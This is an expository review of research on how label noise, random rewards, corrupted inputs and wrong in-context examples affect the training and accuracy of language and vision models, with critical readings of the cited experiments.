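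Random marking errors do not always prevent a model from improving. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 although the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed with 30% reversed, so the tolerance may come from Qwen rather than from the training method.

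### Accuracy gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with correct rewards and with rewards that carried no useful signal. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, by 24.1 points when answers matching a wrong answer key were rewarded, and by 21.4 points when a random half of the answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the rewards without a useful signal, or got worse.

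Random rewards favour no answer on average, yet they have a consistent effect. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token at 0.85 would reach the limit only at 1.02, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies to it. In their account, this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to write.

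Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code while solving a problem, although nothing runs the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards increased the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training, which is good evidence that much of the gain from training came from a skill the model already had. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse.

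The starting score may also have been too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the standard chat format lowers the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restores the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting alone achieves.

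### Memorised problems

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to data contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pre-training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set.

They then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports the memorisation explanation, and traces the change to particular layers of the network. But it treats questions that the model gets wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it tries to explain.

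Memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, though. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They also calculated that clipping is too weak to give a useful learning signal. They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model, because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

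In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea with two saved versions of OLMo-2. One came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after some training on more selected, task-focused data. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both. The test used synthetic arithmetic problems, and each row summarises 16 runs.

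| Source of the stored answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so answer quality cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues argue that the later version had abilities it did not yet use reliably, and that training can bring these out even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

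The prompt matters too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one model's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

These results rule out leaked answers as the only cause. Random rewards are still not a practical training method, because the average gains are far smaller than the best ones and finding the best run requires correct answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

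### An answer key that was partly right

At least part of the gain from wrong answer keys has a simpler explanation, which is that some of the "wrong" answers were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the key that Shao and colleagues had used and found that this was true of at least 16.4% of them. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were in a form that the checking software failed to recognise.

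After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with truly wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. As the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

Training on entirely wrong answers made the model slightly more accurate. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box, so the gain probably came from learning the format. When given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

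The effect of wrong answers depends on their source. These were Qwen's own earlier mistakes, so the model could easily reproduce them and earned rewards 149% higher on average than with correct answers. Training therefore reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer key with random numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A random key differs from a random reward, which accepts half of all answers regardless of content.

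They also studied real human errors in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 sampled examples. Five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than on the corrected one. This is stronger evidence about practical training than the tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the errors are natural, the models are varied, and the test questions had also been corrected.

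### Wrong steps on the way to an answer

A system that checks only the final answer can reward a solution with wrong reasoning. Developers also fine-tune models on written solutions, where each step is a training target. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) analyses the effect of wrong steps in a task simple enough to prove results about.

In the parity task, the input is a list of 128 numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct output is the product of 64 of them, and the model has to learn which 64. A worked solution breaks this into 63 steps. The first 32 steps each multiply two relevant inputs, the next 16 multiply pairs of those results, and so on until one number remains. During training, the model receives the result of every step as a target, and some of these targets have the wrong sign.

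Consider a step $c=a\times b$. Flipping the sign of $c$ alone makes the example misleading, but flipping both $a$ and $c$ leaves the equation true. Let $q$ be the share of examples in which the flips break the equation. If the inputs are uniformly random, the signal that tells the model which two numbers to multiply is proportional to

$$1-2q.$$

The signal disappears when $q$ reaches one half. Yin and colleagues prove that, for very long inputs, training succeeds only if $q$ stays below one half at every step, since one unlearned step ruins the final product. An attacker could therefore sabotage training by flipping half of the results at a single step, which is about 0.8% of all step results when there are 63 steps. Independent flips spread over all the steps would, in theory, have to approach 50% of the results to have the same effect.

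The theorem implies that the position of the errors makes no difference as long as $q$ stays below one half at every step, but in experiments with a one-layer Transformer it did. Flipping 40% of the results at the first two steps, a rate within the theorem's limit, left a high error after 5,000 passes through the data. Yin and colleagues explain that the theorem applies only to inputs far longer than anyone could test.

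They also changed the distribution of the training inputs, so that in some examples all 64 relevant numbers were equal. This makes the task easier for a model that predicts the product directly, because it reveals which numbers belong together, but it was harmful for a model trained on the steps. Every pair of relevant numbers in these examples has the same product, so the examples don't show which pair a step should multiply.

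The 0.8% figure is not an estimate for real language models. In parity, one wrong sign always reverses the final answer, but someone writing out a solution can notice a mistake and correct it a few lines later. The proof also covers only one way of dividing the task into steps.

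## Misspelled, noisy or corrupted training inputs

A training example can have a correct label and a damaged input, such as a misspelled review or a grainy photograph. Whether the damage harms the model depends on how it affects the relation between input and label.

In the film-review example, suppose typing errors move each training score by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 at random, while the labels stay correct. Two thirds of the reviews that now score 5 are negative, and two thirds of those that now score 6 are positive, so the best cut-off is still 5.5 and the model makes no errors on clean reviews. If a faulty form instead adds 2 to every training score, the cut-off moves to 7.5, and the model misclassifies the one in eight clean reviews that score 7.

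Random noise can even help. Suppose a model predicts a number $y$ as $w\cdot x$, and each component of $x$ receives independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(y-w\cdot(x+\delta))^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The extra term penalises large weights, so the noise acts as regularisation, which limits how complicated the learned rule can be. This helps when large weights would only fit chance details of a small dataset, but does harm when the true relation needs them.

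### Flipped targets, typing errors and grammar errors

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of damaged inputs and damaged targets in the fine-tuning data of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The tasks are classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, locating the answer to a question within a passage, and translating English into French. Each model was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, or 20,000 for translation, and tested on 1,000 clean examples.

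The experiment damaged 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples in one of three ways:

- **Flips** replace the target with the opposite label, another question's answer or an unrelated French sentence.
- **Typing errors** change one character in about 10% of the input's words.
- **Grammar errors** swap forms such as "is" and "are" or "a" and "an" in the input, at a rate of about 15% of words.

The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 for questions, and BLEU for translation, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

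| Task | Model | Clean | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | 40% typing errors | 40% grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
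| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

At 40%, flips did the most damage in all nine rows, lowering scores by an average of 21% of their clean value. The average is about 16% without GPT-2's translations, which were hardly usable even after clean training.

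The paper also reports that typing errors mostly improved the results, but its scores rose in only 12 of 27 settings with typing errors and 16 of 27 with grammar errors, which is close to what chance would give if neither had any effect. Most of the changes are too small to detect with 1,000 test examples. Qwen2's question answering is the most likely to have really benefited, because it improved by 1.6 to 2.7 points in all six settings. But all six comparisons use the same clean run, so one unusually low clean score would produce the same pattern. GPT-2's question-answering score of 44.0 looks like a fluke or a misprint, because its scores with fewer typing errors were 35.3 and 34.9.

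The conclusion that wrong labels are the most harmful kind of noise is harder to accept, because the amounts of noise differ so much. Typing errors in 10% of the words in 40% of the texts affect only about 4% of all input words, while a flipped label makes the whole target wrong. Misspelled text can also keep its meaning. One of the paper's examples, "The fodo was terrible and the service was even wrse", is still plainly negative. The training loss also covers only the target's tokens, so the models are never trained to produce the misspelled words.

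An experiment comparable to label flipping would replace the whole input. In translation, a French sentence paired with an unrelated English one is the same kind of faulty example whichever side was replaced, so the damage should be about equal. In review classification with two equally common classes, a random review would still fit its label half the time, so replacing 40% of the reviews would amount to flipping 20% of the labels. Qwen2's accuracy fell to 90.7% with 20% of the labels flipped. The results show only that light misspelling is nearly harmless on these tasks.

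The flipped labels may also do more harm than ordinary annotation mistakes. In an appendix, GPT-2's accuracy with 40% of labels flipped is 82.3% when the reviews were picked at random and 75.5% when they were picked for their influence on the model. The main results include the 75.5% figure.

Relying on single runs is another weakness. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on questions with 30% of labels flipped and 73.9 with 40% flipped, although more wrong labels should not improve the score. On sentiment with 40% flipped, three further Llama-2 runs with different random seeds scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may have learned the reversed labels or written something other than a label. Because runs vary this much, one run per setting cannot show how the harm to Llama-2 grows with the noise rate.

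### Changes inside the fine-tuned models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also compares each model trained on damaged data with its counterpart trained on clean data, layer by layer. It measures how much the attention weights differ and whether the most-attended tokens stay in the same order. It then tests how much each layer encodes about the task. For sentiment, it trains a linear classifier on each layer's vectors. For the other two tasks, it passes those vectors through the output layer and records how highly the correct first token ranks.

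Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same test examples:

$$\text{CKA}(H,\tilde H)=\frac{\lVert \tilde H^{\top}H\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{\top}H\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde H^{\top}\tilde H\rVert_F}$$

The rows of $H$ and $\tilde H$ are the examples' vectors in the clean and the noisy model, after subtracting the average vector, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. Pairs of clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while pairs of a clean and a noisy model scored 0.11 to 0.42.

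The arrangement changed most under flips, generally in the later layers, which encode most of the information about the task. It changed even for examples whose predictions stayed the same. For Qwen2 on sentiment with 40% flips, last-layer CKA was 0.61 for those examples and 0.26 for examples whose predictions changed.

The order of the most-attended tokens changed little. The paper infers that noise mainly alters the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, and has little effect on attention. But attention also passes on value vectors, which can change while the attention weights stay the same, so stable weights are weaker evidence about what attention carries from one token to another. The averages over all heads and tokens could also hide large changes in a few heads.

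### Heavier damage to instructions

Much heavier damage to inputs can also leave scores nearly unchanged. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models on about 123,000 instructions with correct answers. They damaged up to 100% of the instructions, for example by misspelling, deleting or shuffling a quarter of the words. After training on only damaged instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.6% on MMLU and 82.0% on GSM8K, compared with 78.1% and 82.3% after training on clean ones.

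In a separate test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words of every instruction. The model scored 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 56.0% after clean training, a difference no larger than the standard deviation of about 2 points.

They suggest that the damage acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that scores on these benchmarks barely depend on the fine-tuning. The smaller Llama scored 65.8% on MMLU before any fine-tuning, 65.8% after fine-tuning on clean instructions and 66.0% after fine-tuning on fully damaged ones. The damage also did not affect the answers or any text that came with the instruction, such as a paragraph to summarise, and these often reveal the task.

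### Trapped by simplicity

Losing a few words matters more when the label depends on every detail. In experiments presented at ICLR 2026, Peters and colleagues tested this case by flipping each bit of a training string with probability $p$ while keeping the label and the test strings clean.

Each label depends on only $k$ of the bits, so the labeling function is a $k$-junta. Two well-known juntas are the $k$-sparse parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and the $k$-sparse majority, which is 1 when at least half of them are.

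Transformers recovered some of these functions well. At modest noise rates, the median Transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs on majorities of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50. Transformers also learned a parity of four bits among 20 more often than LSTMs did, though both failed in many runs.

For parities and for majorities of an odd number of bits, the correct rule is also the best predictor from noisy inputs. That need not hold for a majority of four bits. Suppose $p=0.32$ and a noisy string has a single 1 among its relevant bits. The clean string had two or more 1s with probability 54%, so the best guess is 1, although a clean string with a single 1 has the label 0. The best rule for the noisy data answers 1 unless all four bits are 0, and it is wrong on 4 of the 16 clean patterns. More training data would not correct this error, because this rule is the best one for the noisy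 data.

Peters and colleagues measure a function's simplicity by its sensitivity,

$$I[f]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P\big(f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big),$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. This is the average number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. It is 1.5 for the four-bit majority and 0.5 for the rule that replaces it. Noise usually lowers the sensitivity of the best rule because it blends each string's label with those of similar strings. For random functions of many bits, the average falls from $n/2$ to about

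$$\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $q=2p(1-p)$ is the chance that two noisy copies of the same bit differ. The average is $0.43n$ at 10% noise and $0.24n$ at 30%.

In experiments on 3,200 random juntas of five to eight bits, the best rule for noisy inputs was never more sensitive than the true function. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, with little overfitting, but generally failed on clean inputs.

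This failure can occur without a preference for simple functions, since any learner that fits the noisy data well enough would end up with the wrong rule. To isolate the preference, Peters and colleagues chose a true function and a simpler, much less sensitive rule that predict the noisy labels almost equally well. Transformers learned the simpler rule. LSTMs learned neither, because they memorised the training examples.

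They then added the term $-\lambda I[\hat f]$ to the loss, where $\hat f$ is the learned function, to reward sensitive solutions. (The abstract describes the opposite, a penalty on high sensitivity.) For a narrow range of $\lambda$, Transformers now learned the true function. This is good evidence that their preference for low sensitivity determines which rule they learn when several fit about equally well. The reward generally did not help them learn the four-bit majority, where the simpler rule fits the noisy data clearly better.

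The trap requires high noise rates, and the experiments used only independent flips on uniformly random strings. Ordinary text is more redundant, and a review usually contains several signs of its sentiment, so one misspelling rarely changes the best guess. A single wrong digit, however, can change the answer to a sum. For this reason, Peters and colleagues expect noisy text to harm the learning of arithmetic, but they did not test this on language.

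### Random tokens in pre-training text

In pre-training, each token is a target and then part of the input for later tokens, so random tokens corrupt both inputs and targets. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on web text with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20%. Their explanation is that random text is so unlike ordinary text that a model can fit it with little effect on its predictions for ordinary text.

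Noise affected downstream tasks even less. Ru and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its features for four text classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% after pre-training on clean data and 71.3% after pre-training on data with 20% noise.

One model was trained with 5% noise from a narrow range of tokens, drawn from a bell curve over the vocabulary. It had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% uniform noise, but the linear classifier's accuracy was 1.4 points lower, at 69.8%. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised accuracy to 71.1%, the same as after clean pre-training. The useful information was therefore still in the features, but harder for a linear classifier to extract.

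A small rise in loss can still be expensive to undo. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trained small Transformers on up to 10 billion tokens and damaged up to half of the text samples by replacing half of each one's tokens. They fitted the test loss with

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of data and $Q$ the share of undamaged samples. The other letters are constants. For language modelling, $\gamma$ was 0.40 and $\beta$ was 0.40. For translation, with damage that blanked out half of a sample's tokens, they were 0.17 and 0.25.

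Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from $\gamma<1$ that damage shrinks the effective amount of data less than proportionally. But the effective amount is $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$, since $D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}=(D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta})^{\beta}$, so their conclusion requires $\gamma/\beta<1$. This ratio is about 0.7 for translation, which supports their claim, but about 1.0 for language modelling, which does not. In language modelling, damaging half of the samples raised the loss as much as discarding them, even though half of the tokens in each damaged sample were intact. With their fitted constants, this damage raises the loss on the 10-billion-token dataset by only about 1.4%, but making up for it would take twice as much data.

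Random tokens can also make training diverge, meaning that the loss rises and stays high. Ru and colleagues did not observe this, but Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) did in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 seeds per setting. No run on clean text diverged. Among 540-million-parameter models, no runs diverged with 30% noise and all diverged with 70%.

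The type of noise explains part of the disagreement. Ru and colleagues drew most of their random tokens from the whole vocabulary. Noise in real data, such as strings of hexadecimal code, uses few different tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that smaller noise vocabularies caused more failures. The choice of tokens in the noise vocabulary made almost no difference. Inserting random tokens between the original ones caused more failures than replacing original tokens with random ones.

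Deeper models were also more likely to fail. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs with only 5% noise, while widening a 10-layer model had little effect. Failed runs had unusually large products of queries and keys, which push softmax towards putting all its weight on one token. Normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them prevented every failure in the 540-million-parameter models, even with 70% noise. However, more noise still meant a higher loss on clean tokens in runs that succeeded.

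*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tested how noise in pre-training data affects later reinforcement learning on a synthetic reasoning problem. Randomly flipping the final token of pre-training examples lowered the model's accuracy at the start of reinforcement learning, but barely changed how many samples it then needed.

### Noisy images in pre-training

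For images, noise in pre-training has a much larger effect on later accuracy, at least at the levels tested. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. They then froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its features. The noise levels are standard deviations on the 0–255 pixel scale.

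| Noise in the training images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on equally noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | |
| 100 | 74.1% | 70.7% |
| 255 | 61.6% | 51.0% |

The middle column shows the harm from damaged training data alone, which is 4.9 points at the lower noise level and 17.4 at the higher one. Noise in the test images takes off a further 3.4 and 10.6 points. The linear classifier was also trained on noisy images, so some of the loss may come from that stage.

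Training DINOv2 for longer reduced the damage from noisy images. On a 100-class subset with noise of 100, accuracy on noisy images rose from 55.4% after 200 passes through the data to 71.6% after 1,000. The gap to a model trained and tested on clean images shrank from 18.7 to 9.8 points, but even after 1,000 passes, no model trained on noisy images matched the clean-trained one. DINOv2 trains without labels, so it cannot memorise wrong ones as a classifier can.

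Noise that covers every training image removes fine detail from the whole dataset, unlike noise that a developer adds to parts of clean images, as *FastDINOv2* (2025) does in the last quarter of training. Lu and colleagues found that even denoising a fully noisy dataset before training recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

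## Wrong labels and unfamiliar tasks in the prompt

Unlike wrong labels in fine-tuning data, wrong labels in a prompt don't change a model's weights, but they can still change its answer because the solved examples act as a small training set. Suppose a prompt lists four film reviews with their verdicts, followed by a fifth review without one. Attention carries information from the four reviews and verdicts into the vector at the end of the prompt, and the output layer predicts the fifth verdict from that vector. The next prompt starts from the same weights, so the labels in this one don't affect it.

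Label noise here means that some examples in the prompt have wrong answers. Researchers still grade the model on the correct answer to the final question, called the query. Distribution shift can affect the inputs, which may look unlike those in pre-training, or the task, which is the rule that links inputs to answers. A prompt may involve a task that was rare or absent in pre-training.

### One wrong pair among four

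Take the rule $y=2x$ and a prompt with the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 8) and (5, 10). The query is $x=3$, so the correct answer is 6. A simple attention layer can predict a weighted average of the examples' answers:

$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},\qquad s_i=-(x_i-x)^2$$

The score $s_i$ is highest for examples close to the query. The attention temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the layer favours them. The original Transformer fixes it at $\sqrt{d_k}$. (The temperature used for picking the next token is a separate setting.)

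Now suppose that one answer in the prompt is too high by 6. The table gives the prediction in three cases.

| Temperature | Query 3, error in the pair at 4 | Query 3, error in the pair at 5 | Query 4.5, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Very high | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Correct answer | 6 | 6 | 9 |

At temperature 1, the wrong pair at 4 gets 48% of the weight. At a very high temperature, every pair gets 25%, which halves the error. But a high temperature increases the error if the wrong pair is far from the query. It also makes the prediction for 4.5 less accurate even when every label is correct, because the layer averages in examples that have little to do with the query.

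### The best temperature

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, calculate the best compromise for linear regression. Each prompt has its own rule $y=w\cdot x$ plus random error, and the model uses a simplified form of softmax attention. It is pre-trained at temperature 1 on inputs and rules with variance 1. If the variance of the inputs changes to $a$, that of the rules to $b$ and that of the errors to $\sigma^2$, the best temperature is roughly

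$$\tau_{\text{opt}}\approx a+\frac{1}{l}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+a\,d\right),$$

where $l$ is the length of the prompt and $d$ the number of components in each input.

More label noise raises the best temperature, but the effect shrinks as the prompt gets longer. With $d=l=50$, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 5 moves the best temperature from 2.0 to 2.5. With $l=500$, it moves only from 1.10 to 1.15. Doubling the input variance doubles the best temperature at any prompt length.

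The formula also gives a best temperature of 2.0 when $d=l=50$ and there is no distribution shift. Some of the gain from adjusting the temperature therefore comes from correcting for a short prompt, not for noise or shift.

Demir and Doğan also tested temperature adjustment on Llama2-7B, an open language model from 2023, using science questions whose demonstrations included wrong but plausible answers. In one test, 60% of the demonstrations were wrong, and in another, the number of wrong ones out of six varied. Adjusting the temperature in every layer raised the share of exactly correct answers, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong demonstrations. The theorem does not cover models like this one, so they estimated a good temperature from the average and spread of its attention scores.

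### Small Transformers trained to learn from prompts

In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 12-layer Transformers on prompts containing error-free examples of linear rules with 20 inputs. They then added six types of noise to the answers in new prompts and estimated how strong each type could be before it visibly affected the predictions. The limits were 1.10 for uniform noise, 0.45 for Gaussian, 0.43 for Poisson and 0.39 for exponential. The lowest limits were 0.23 for multiplicative noise, which changes each answer in proportion to its size, and 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise, which changes only a few answers.

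Cheng and colleagues call this notable resilience, but the noise is mild. The Gaussian limit is a tenth of the standard deviation of the correct answers, which is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The limits are also on different scales, so the lower limit for multiplicative noise does not mean it is more harmful. Multiplicative noise of 0.23 gives errors with a standard deviation of about 1.0, which is larger than that of the Gaussian errors at their limit.

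Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule, predicts very poorly when the prompt has about 20 examples for 20 unknowns, because it fits every error in the answers. The Transformer kept improving as the number of examples passed this point. Models trained on noisy answers did even better when the test noise was above 0.5, but the smallest, with three layers, became noticeably worse on clean prompts.

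Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, worked out how a small Transformer classifies from examples. Their model uses only attention, and each prompt contains 64 labelled points in three classes. During training they randomly reordered the input features and the classes inside every layer, which forced the weights into a pattern simple enough to read. Each layer approximately computes

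$$A=\text{softmax}(\alpha XX^{\top}+\gamma YY^{\top}),\quad X\leftarrow X+\alpha' AX,\quad Y\leftarrow Y+\gamma' AY,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the points, the rows of $Y$ are their labels, and the Greek letters are learned numbers. Every point moves towards the average of points that resemble it or share its label. This resembles mean shift, an older method for finding clusters. The query has no label at first, so it moves towards the points it resembles and picks up their label. Predictions from these equations agreed closely with those of an ordinarily trained Transformer ($R^2\approx0.9$).

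Lutz and colleagues then retrained the models on prompts in which each label had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random wrong class. The same pattern appeared in the weights, and the models were about as accurate as logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard classifiers.

Averaging explains why such noise does limited harm. If the three classes are equally common and have centres $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$, the points labelled A have the average

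$$0.7\mu_A+0.15\mu_B+0.15\mu_C=0.55\mu_A+0.15(\mu_A+\mu_B+\mu_C).$$

The last term is the same for every label, so the three averages keep their arrangement and only move closer together. If the wrong labels all came from one neighbouring class, the average for A would be $0.7\mu_A+0.3\mu_C$, which is closer to C. Lutz and colleagues did not test that kind of noise.

The procedure can answer the query correctly without correcting the wrong labels. Lutz and colleagues prove that when shared labels dominate the attention weights, every example keeps its original label, so the correct examples outnumber the wrong ones. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) calls a similar outcome in-context benign overfitting: the model reproduces the wrong labels in the prompt but still answers the query correctly.

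### Tasks that were rare or absent in pre-training

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a guarantee for prompts whose tasks have a different distribution from those in pre-training. Their tasks are regression problems of varying smoothness $\beta$, where smoother functions are easier to learn. With $n$ examples of a function of $d$ inputs, the average squared error beyond unavoidable noise is at most

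$$C\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

No method can improve on this rate, even if it is given the test distribution in advance. For $d=1$, ten times as many examples cut the bound by a factor of 6.3 if $\beta=2$ and 7.7 if $\beta=4$. The model gets the faster rate when the function is smoother, without being given the smoothness.

The measure of shift is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\mu}{\pi}\right)^2\right]-1,$$

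where $\pi$ is the distribution of tasks in pre-training and $\mu$ the one at test time. If a task makes up 1% of pre-training and all of the test, the divergence is 99. In the proof, the shift multiplies only one source of error, which is how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor on its pre-training tasks. The multiplier is $\sqrt{\chi^2+1}$, here 10, and a large enough model with enough pre-training data can make the product as small as desired. Ma and colleagues do not say how large is large enough, only that the requirement grows with the shift.

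The test tasks must also lie within the support of the pre-training tasks, meaning roughly that pre-training could have produced them. If $\mu$ gives weight to tasks that $\pi$ never produces, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

Ma and colleagues checked the result with a 24-layer Transformer and 30 examples per prompt. In pre-training, some of the numbers that define each function ranged from −1 to 1. Narrowing that range to 0 to 1 at test time, which stays within the support, barely changed the error. They also ran simulations outside the support, with ranges of 0 to 2 and 1 to 2. The theory gives no bound on the error there, and they list a change of support among the cases where fine-tuning may still help.

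### Whether language models use the labels at all

The small Transformers had to learn from the examples, because nothing else revealed the rule. A language model that classifies film reviews already knows what praise looks like. If its accuracy survives wrong labels, it may be relying on the correct majority, or it may be ignoring the labels. Several tests can tell these apart in a two-class task:

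| Labels in the prompt | If the model ignores them | If the model learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| A few wrong | No loss | Small loss |
| Random | No loss | Larger loss |
| All reversed | No loss | Accuracy below 50% |
| "Foo" and "bar" instead of real class names | Accuracy near 50% | Small loss |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) started the debate by replacing the labels of the examples in the prompt with random ones. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-3, mostly with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The researchers concluded that the examples mainly show the model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and what format to use.

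*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found a much larger effect with a different scoring method and more datasets. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, or roughly 15 points when half were wrong. On one hate speech dataset, it fell by 0.8 points per percentage point. The least sensitive datasets were mostly ones where the models barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so there was little accuracy to lose.

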